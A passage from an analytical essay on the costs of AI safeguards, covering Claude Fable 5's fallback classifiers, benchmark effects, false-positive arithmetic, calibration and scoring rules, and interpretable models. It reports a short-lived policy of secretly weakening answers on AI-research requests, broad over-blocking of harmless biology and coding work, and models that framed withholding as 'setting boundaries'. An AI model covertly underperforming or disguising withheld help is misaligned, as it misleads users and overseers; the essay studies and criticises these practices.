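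How wide the margin should be depends on guesses about H, and people at Anthropic seem to have expected to narrow it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### How often the fallback answered

In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5 involved no fallback, and that in these the model performed as well as Mythos 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. On a different test, built from professional work such as documents and slides, the firm recorded fallbacks on 2% of tasks. These figures are compatible because Anthropic counted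 its users' sessions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with biology, while the index contains an unusual number of hard science questions.

The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways. In one set of results, Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and in the other, every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives both:

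| | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index hardly changed, but Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The test has 198 questions, so the drop amounts to about 75 questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists two other broad knowledge tests and one command-line test among those the refusals mainly affected.

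Someone revising for a biology exam in Anthropic's app gets the fallback model's answers to blocked questions. That system scores 93% on GPQA, close to the 94.1% that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5 without safeguards. A developer who has not switched on the fallback gets a system that scores 56%. How much a block reduces accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether a fallback model answers instead, at least for questions it can answer almost as well as Mythos 5.

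The loss is larger on longer tasks. Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long tasks whose outcomes a computer can check. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. On tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%. The two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% doesn't reliably measure the loss. Assuming Fable 5 would have kept its seven-point lead on the tasks it handed over, switching lowered the overall pass rate by about 2.5 points.

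That estimate is rough, and the published figures are slightly inconsistent. With 35% of tasks diverted, pass rates of 22.8% and 17.6% would average about 21%, but the reported combined rate is 22.0%. The safeguards also don't explain why Fable 5 finished behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which passed 24.0% overall, because Fable 5 was already a point behind on the tasks it completed alone.

When the blocks fall on a few subjects, an average over all users is a poor measure of the effect on any one of them. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. In June, a virologist paid the same price for Fable 5 as a lawyer but mostly got Opus 4.8.

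Evaluators had trouble seeing this because Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. Anthropic can also adjust its classifiers at any time, so any score measured with safeguards on is specific to the date of the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that evaluators should report both a model's best performance and the performance a developer can count on.

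Anthropic also required all users of the two models to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, so that it could investigate misuse and find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept its secret questions. Keeping logs is one of the less burdensome ways to hold a model to account, but it can deter users who have confidential information to protect.

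### The same tests with and without safeguards

Anthropic ran several tests on both versions, with Fable 5's safeguards and fallback switched on. These are the scores in percent, with Opus 4.8 for comparison:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder faults) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
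| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Toolathlon (office and data tasks with many tools) | 61.7 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

On four of the five tests, the safeguards lowered the score by half a point or less. Anyone who uses the model to fix ordinary software or fill in spreadsheets loses almost nothing.

Terminal-Bench is the exception. A safeguard interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. The new model beat Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points without safeguards but by only 1.6 points with them, so the public received less than a third of the improvement on this test.

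If the interrupted attempts account for the whole 3.7-point loss, they lost about 18 points on average, over three times the usual gap between the two models. The stronger model may help most on tasks that resemble security work, or changing models in the middle of a task may itself lower scores. The test has only 89 different tasks, so chance could also account for part of the loss.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic did not report separate scores for Fable 5, because the classifiers blocked so consistently that it performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. For biology too, it published results mainly for Mythos 5. The difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is thus a fair estimate of what Fable 5's users lost on questions that fell back:

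| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks | 88.4 | 8.8 | 79.6 |
| Reproducing known software vulnerabilities | 83.8 | 78.1 | 5.7 |
| Clinical tasks written by doctors | 66.0 | 56.9 | 9.1 |
| Inferring what a molecule does from its structure | 87.2 | 79.0 | 8.2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7 | 59.6 | 7.1 |
| Analysing single-cell gene data | 59.3 | 58.2 | 1.1 |

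The 80-point loss in the first row is what the safeguard is for. The biology losses are mostly a side effect, and they are much smaller, partly because Opus 4.8 is already good at biology. They may also understate what a researcher gives up. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time, and a hypothesis can matter more than a few extra correct answers. (The scientists work for the company that sells the model.)

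The cybersecurity safeguards also block some ordinary engineering. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a finished program, such as a widely used database or a video converter, along with its documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Anthropic's cyber classifiers block this kind of reconstruction, so Fable 5 has no score of its own. Mythos 5 passed between 84% and 93% of the hidden checks, depending on the number of attempts, and Opus 4.8 between 79% and 88%.

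Counting refusals would miss nearly all of these losses. In Anthropic's standard test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API, and Opus 4.8 refused 0.35%. The test presumably doesn't count an answer from the fallback model as a refusal, so a company can report almost no refusals even when a whole profession is getting answers from an older model.

### Why a good classifier blocks mostly harmless requests

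Harmful requests are rare, so false positives are hard to avoid. Suppose users send a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
| Allowed | 1 | 989,901 |

The classifier blocks about 10,000 harmless requests in order to stop 99 harmful ones. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the classifier detects, and f its false positive rate, then the chance that a blocked request is harmful is

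hd / (hd + f(1 − h)) = 99 / 10,098, or about 1%.

So a blocked request almost certainly came from an innocent user, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

If the developer cuts false positives by 85% and still catches 99 of the harmful requests, the system blocks about 1,500 harmless requests. The share of blocked requests that are harmful rises to about 6%, and the system blocks 15 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, down from 101.

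Who benefits from the cut depends on which false positives it removed. In a hypothetical case, professional biologists sent 3,000 of the million requests, all harmless, and the classifier blocked half of them. The other 8,500 or so false positives came from patients and students, who sent nearly all the remaining requests and had fewer than one in a hundred blocked. The developer then trains the classifier to recognise ordinary health questions, which removes all 8,500. False positives fall by 85%, but the classifier still blocks half of the biologists' requests.

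### How the cost changed after launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the terms of Leike's 2022 post, the company accepted a performance tax in biology to avoid a time-to-deployment tax in every field.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes how the company then narrowed the block. The classifier learns from written rules about which content to allow or block. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training examples from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a blood test, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and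 doctors could use it for more clinical work.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic doesn't count these blocks as mistakes, because the classifier is meant to stop dual-use requests, which could serve either a good purpose or a bad one. A vaccine researcher with a harmless question about a virus would call the block a false positive, but even a classifier that worked perfectly by Anthropic's standard would send that researcher to the fallback.

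The words of a request may not reveal its purpose. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A question about those toxins could come from a drug company or from a poisoner. A classifier given only the question has to treat both the same way, much as the bank in the earlier lending example had to treat all applicants with short credit histories.

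Verified access lets a developer decide what to allow based on who is asking, so it can restore capability for approved users without unblocking the same requests for everybody. At launch, Anthropic planned to let a small number of life scientists use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still on. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals access to several of its models, including Mythos, with safeguards that allow more biology. Vetting takes time and depends on somebody's judgment of who counts as a professional, and a capable researcher outside the programme still gets the fallback.

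A better fallback model also reduced the loss in answer quality from blocking. By August, Fable 5 was falling back to Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, and Fable 5 scored 60 with its fallback switched on. A blocked request therefore no longer meant a worse answer on average for general work. It still did in dangerous areas of biology, since Anthropic uses Opus 5 as a fallback because it's less capable there.

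The safeguards became more disruptive for programmers in July, when Anthropic restored access to both models after a suspension and added a cybersecurity classifier in response to a reported weakness. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It also said that the behaviour that prompted the change gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, which suggests that the extra false positives prevented little harm.

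The next version, released in September, was again one model in two forms with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals were still frequent on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench, 23 of 267 attempts (about 9%) needed the fallback. That is less than half the rate Anthropic had measured for Fable 5, though the two testers used different set-ups. Counting those 23 attempts as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, so about 16 of them had succeeded with the fallback's help.

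Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the fallback produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output across the whole index. The earlier 8% figure counted tasks, while this one counts pieces of text, so comparing them doesn't show that fallbacks became rarer.

How often Fable 5.1 refused biology problems also depended on the software used to run it. LatchBio, a company that makes tests for biological data analysis, gave the model the same problems about gene activity in slices of tissue using two different programs. The model refused 49.3% of the time when a program called Pi ran it as an agent, and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's own program, Claude Code. It did not refuse simple genomic tasks, such as counting the differences between a sample and a reference sequence. A biologist deciding whether to pay for the model would need to test it on their own work and with their own software.

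Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores with safeguards on unless it states otherwise, so most of them measure what the public receives. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Mythos 5 had scored 64.5% without safeguards in June. Test conditions may have changed, but on this measure the safeguarded model the public got in November outscored the unrestricted one Anthropic's selected partners had in June. A user who can wait may lose only a few months from a safeguard of this kind, but someone with an urgent vaccine project loses more. The test also doesn't measure how Fable 5.2 handles the virology that Anthropic deliberately blocks.

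### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also launched with a limit that users could not see, although they could see when the biology and cybersecurity safeguards had acted. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the paragraph describing it from the original 319-page system card. If a request concerned frontier language models, such as how to build the systems that train them or design chips for them, Anthropic would make the model less effective without telling the user. It could alter the prompt, shift the model's internal representations or adjust a small set of weights. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

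Researchers objected within hours. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease would find the model "a bit dumb" on the AI part of their work. Anthropic had described a narrower target, but a cancer researcher can't check whether a hidden limit is that narrow in practice.

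Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected to the limit itself, so making it visible would not answer his objection. He argued that if the aim was to slow AI development, the company with the best model should stop using it for its own AI research, and everyone else should have access to it. Anthropic was doing the reverse, which he thought would both advance the frontier and concentrate power.

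Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 and users would be notified, as already happened with biology requests. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limit. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and this had let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Its spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

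The explanation is plausible. A visible block shows a determined user roughly where the boundary lies, so the developer needs a wider safety margin to keep that user away from the material it wants to protect. The wider margin also blocks more harmless requests, so in this case openness about the constraint affected innocent users in addition to the constraint itself. Anthropic has not published false positive rates for the hidden and visible versions, so nobody outside the company can tell how many more harmless requests were blocked.

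Hiding the limit harmed users in ways that a count of false positives doesn't measure. A researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days testing it before giving up, whereas one who sees a notice can try another model at once. The harm also extends beyond the 0.03%. When a training program fails after a researcher follows Fable 5's advice, the researcher can't tell whether the cause is a bug, an ordinary error by the model or a secret limit. That makes every answer on the subject less useful, including those that Anthropic did not weaken.

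There was a similar gap in accountability. Because Anthropic had published the policy, critics could attack it and get it changed. But the company could not have been held to account for any particular use of the policy, because users who don't know that a limit has affected their answer have no reason to complain. A notice gives those users something to contest, even if it means that more people see notices.

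## Separating what a model knows from what it guesses

A lawyer gets no notice when a model guesses at a precedent, but will still be responsible for filing an invented case. Users of Fable 5, by comparison, got a notice whenever another model answered in its place.

The relevant norm is that one should assert only what one has grounds for, but philosophers disagree about its exact form. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) lists rival versions, on which people may assert something only if they know it, only if they believe it, only if they are justified in believing it, or only if it is true. When luck is involved, a statement can satisfy one version and violate another. For example, a doctor might quote a wrong dose from a guideline withdrawn an hour earlier, while a student might get an answer right by tossing a coin. Only the doctor has good grounds for the statement and can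 give a forum a decent account of it, so the version about justification fits accountability best.

The standard view is that a person or company gives that account for a chatbot's statements. Williams and Bayne discuss a version that Nickel proposed in 2013, which compares a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. Williams and Bayne object that often nobody clearly fills the father's role, much as nobody could be found to answer for the OpenClaw agent.

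Whoever answers for a model's statements needs to know which ones to check. Suppose a model supplies 100 citations for a legal brief, and ten are wrong. If they all look alike, the lawyer has to check all 100 or risk filing ten wrong ones. If the model marks 20 as doubtful, and those include eight of the wrong ones, the lawyer can catch eight of the ten errors with a fifth of the work, even though the model is no more accurate than before. The marks also make it easier to blame a lawyer who files a doubtful citation without checking it.

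### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

Researchers often measure how far a model falls short with the expected calibration error. They sort its answers into groups by confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

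error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|.

If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 60 right, and gives another 100 at 50% confidence and gets 50 right, its calibration error is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15.

Calibration is different from knowledge. A model that picks at random on four-option questions and reports 25% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are useless.

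Abstention means declining to answer, usually by saying "I don't know". A calibrated model can abstain sensibly by answering only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. An auditor can check calibration by counting right and wrong answers, but most of what a model reports about its own conduct is harder to check.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

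Some hallucinations originate in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves, roughly, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That result applies to models that try to match their training text. A program that answered from a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

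Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but it often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the usual tests. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a chance p of being right then earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing raises the average score however small p is. If two models are identical except that one always admits when it is unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will get the higher score, and developers who choose between models by their scores will choose it.

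The group examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, might give some. The nine included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which all appeared in the comparison of Fable 5 with Mythos 5. If capability means a score on tests like these, premise 3 is almost certainly true of abstention, because a constraint that makes a model admit ignorance will lower its score even if the model knows just as much as before.

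### A scoring rule that pays for honesty

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost c points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)c

from answering, which is above zero only if p > c/(1 + c). A tester who wants answers only when confidence exceeds t should therefore choose c so that c/(1 + c) = t, which gives

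c = t/(1 − t).

With this penalty, the expected score from answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, as in an ordinary exam.

Suppose two models take a ten-question test. Both know six of the answers and have narrowed each of the other four questions down to four equally likely answers. The honest model answers the six it knows and abstains on the rest. The other model guesses on those four and, on average, gets one right.

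| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Honest model (6 right, 4 unanswered) | Guessing model (7 right, 3 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 75% | 3 | 6 | −2 |
| 90% | 9 | 6 | −20 |

The guessing model scores one point higher on the ordinary exam. The two models tie when the threshold is 25%, the chance that each guess was right, and the honest model scores higher at any threshold above that.

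Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the threshold in the instructions, so that the same model can guess more on one test and less on another. They also want the main benchmarks to include the penalty, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when many other tests reward guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) moved partly in this direction with a June update to its Intelligence Index, which gave 8% of the weight to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and 4% to not hallucinating on it. Under those weights, a model that knows half the answers and abstains on the rest can raise its expected score with one more guess only if that guess is more likely to be right than wrong. But GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which reward guessing, together had 18% of the weight.

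### Whether honest confidence lowers accuracy

Developers train reasoning models with much the same reward as an exam, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q along with each answer, and changed the reward to

reward = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term, known as the Brier score, penalises confident errors and hesitant right answers.

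It might seem that a model could earn more by giving answers it knows to be wrong and reporting no confidence in them. With this reward it can't. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. That reward is p², which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09. If the reward had only the Brier term, the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would get 0, than by giving the first answer, which would average −0.24.

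The proof concerns the best possible behaviour, and training may not reach it. The researchers therefore trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward. They trained one pair on questions about several paragraphs of text and another on mathematics. For the text questions, they removed some of the paragraphs needed for the answer so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

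| Training and test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | Calibration error, ordinary → calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on text questions | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Trained on text questions, six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Trained and tested on mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Trained on mathematics, five other tests | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 |

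Accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points and rose in one case, while calibration improved greatly. But the calibration error on unfamiliar tests was still 0.21 or 0.25, which is too large for a lawyer to rely safely on the confidence figures.

One variant did lose a lot of accuracy. Before the mathematics training, the researchers trained it to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty. It became the best calibrated of all, but scored only 43.8% on the five other tests, almost nine points below the ordinary model. The researchers suspect that the imitation stage made it forget other skills, as happened with the refusal examples in the "Safety Tax" experiments. The calibration reward probably wasn't the cause, because the model trained with that reward but without the imitation stage kept most of its accuracy.

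Stating calibrated confidence also took more computation. On the text questions, the calibrated model wrote 249 tokens per answer, compared with 92 for the ordinary one, because it reasoned about its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When the researchers told it to skip that reasoning, it wrote 113 tokens, and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Some of the extra computation can improve accuracy. When the model answered a question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence picked the right one more often than a simple majority vote.

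A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a second one to estimate whether the first model's answers are right. On the text questions, this gave a calibration error of 0.07 and could not affect accuracy. The drawback is that running two large models is expensive.

Later work takes the same approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer. It aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", wording that allows for a small loss of accuracy.

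### When post-training makes a model overconfident

Ordinary post-training can damage calibration even when it hardly affects accuracy. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven base models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series with their released post-trained versions. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy rose or fell by at most three points. Calibration error was 0.07 or below in every base model and between 0.33 and 0.66 in every post-trained one. The largest post-trained Gemma model was right 47.8% of the time with a calibration error of 0.48, so it must have been nearly certain of almost every answer. OpenAI had seen a milder version of this in GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

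Training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests may make it harder to tell what it knows from what it guesses. A hospital that wants both refusals and honest confidence can't assume that a developer who has worked on refusals has also made the model's confidence reliable. Hu and colleagues study the probabilities behind a model's answers, so the damage may be smaller in what users see. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that models trained with RLHF were better calibrated when they put their confidence into words.

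Model merging, a remedy for the safety tax, also recovers much of the lost calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B, a mixture of 70% post-trained and 30% base weights cut the calibration error on GPQA from 0.320 to 0.065. Its accuracy was 33.0%, compared with 29.1% for the post-trained model and 31.5% for the base model. Hu and colleagues tried a range of mixtures, and picking the best one somewhat overstates the benefit, although an even mixture also did well across their tests. Merged models produced more toxic text as the share of base weights rose, which fits the earlier finding that merging weakens refusals.

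### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test that Artificial Analysis built to measure knowledge and guessing separately. It had 6,000 questions with short, exact answers on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without a search engine or other tools, and the instructions tell them to abstain unless they are confident. The test yields three figures:

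- accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly;
- the hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct one;
- a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to the scoring rule with a threshold of 50%.

The net score is A − h(1 − A), where A is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, so any one of the three figures can be calculated from the other two. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy was (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 59%. The table combines autumn 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) with others calculated this way.

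| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | second only to Claude Fable 5.2, so probably 68% or more | 59% | up to 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49% | 4% | 2 to 4 |

Which of these models is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, as on an ordinary exam, Opus 5.5 scores 65 and Carbon 59. With a penalty of 1 point, Carbon leads by 54 to 48. With a penalty of 9 points, which suits a setting where nobody should act on less than 90% confidence, Carbon scores about 14 and Opus 5.5 about −88.

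A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, at 1%. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, and that score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original 2025 results.

### A loss of ability or of score

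Accuracy includes lucky guesses, which may explain why the models in the table that guess less are also less accurate. Opus 5.5 gave 17 wrong answers per 100 questions. If one in four of its guesses succeeded, it also gave about six right answers by luck, enough to account for its whole lead over Carbon. Nobody outside the companies knows the real success rate. It could be much lower, since many questions require exact names and numbers, and some of the wrong answers may be mistakes the model had learned as facts.

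The models also differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of restraint on any one model. But models with the same accuracy can still guess at different rates. In 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but the hallucination rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4.

Comparing successive models from one company removes some of these differences. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The firm adds that some other models had become less accurate as they guessed less. GPT-6 Astra was a stronger model in general, so its accuracy might have risen further without the restraint. (The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models have since got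 worse, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October.)

A more direct test would give one model the same questions twice, first telling it to answer only when confident and then telling it to make its best guess. If the model gave the missing right answers the second time, it had been able to give them all along and had only withheld them.

Damani and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment by changing the reward while keeping the same starting model. Their calibrated models still answered every question, so abstention could not explain any drop in accuracy, which was between 0 and 1.6 points. This suggests that teaching a model to recognise its guesses takes away little or no ability, though the evidence comes from one small model. When a model does abstain, most of the apparent loss is a lower score on tests that give credit for lucky guesses.

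Abstaining can still make a model less useful. A programmer can test a doubtful bug fix in seconds, so a model that replies "I don't know" withholds something useful, but a patient can't safely test a doubtful dose. A model that gives its best guess with an honest confidence figure serves the programmer as well as one that always guesses, and it lets a pharmacist reject any dose given with less than 99% confidence.

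## Giving reasons that other people can check

If a model reports its confidence honestly, a pharmacist knows which doses to doubt, but not why the model chose them. To be answerable, the model must also give reasons, and three properties of those reasons matter. A reason is readable if the people who need it can follow it, faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer, and checkable if someone can use it to find out whether the answer is right.

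A reason can be readable, checkable or faithful to how the model reached its answer without being all three. Suppose a model answers that 17 × 24 = 408 because it saw that product many times in training, and then writes that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. Anyone can read the working and use it to confirm the answer, but it isn't how the model got there. A printout of every calculation inside the network would be faithful, but nobody could read it.

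Which property matters depends on what the forum wants to know. An engineer who needs a correct product can do without faithfulness, but a regulator who suspects a bank of refusing loans because of race needs it, since a lender can usually find a respectable reason afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues argue that even a reason invented after the event helps an auditor, because it reveals which norms the model appeals to. But in their experiments, models they trained on norm-breaking examples justified withholding information with phrases such as "setting boundaries", which an auditor could mistake for ordinary caution.

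### The older dispute about interpretable models

Before language models became common, the argument was mostly about programs that make predictions from tables of data, such as a defendant's age and past convictions. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow, such as a short list of rules. A black box is too complicated to follow, or its owner keeps it secret. Many researchers assumed that black boxes were more accurate.

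Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. She was writing mainly about data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, was equally accurate. A long form also gives clerks more chances to make a mistake. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

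Rudin also objected to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. A simpler model that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary, and one that doesn't will give some wrong explanations. Even a model that predicts the black box's output well can misrepresent how the black box works. For example, criminal history is correlated with race in American data, so an explanatory model might produce the explanation that a person is predicted to be arrested "because they are black" when the original program never used race.

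Interpretable models sometimes lead to better accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Recent work on data in tables largely supports her. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues trained ten models on 442,067 Americans' survey answers to identify who had had a heart attack. The interpretable model adds up a separate curve for each factor and for some pairs of factors, so a reader can see how much age or smoking contributed. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random person who has had a heart attack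 above a random person who hasn't. The scores ran from 0.8395 to 0.8440, and the interpretable model scored 0.8430. It took 0.1 seconds to assess 88,413 people, while the top-scoring model took 1,154 seconds.

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of model. The researchers calculated the scores above after removing two answers that partly gave away the diagnosis, such as whether the person had had a chest scan. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, 50 times the gap between the interpretable model and the best one.

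At the cut-off the researchers chose, the interpretable model detected 75.4% of women's heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. They could see from its curves that sex also acted through age, general health and smoking. Editing the curves and adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about one percentage point. Separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, even on a black-box model, so reducing the gap didn't require an interpretable model. But the interpretable model did show why just deleting sex from it would have left a gap of about four points.

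Other results are less favourable to interpretable models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, though by a limited margin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found that interpretable models designed to use few terms took significantly longer to train. For tables, the loss of accuracy is often small or absent. But a page of clinical notes has no columns with fixed meanings, and a list of three rules can't summarise it.

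### The legibility tax

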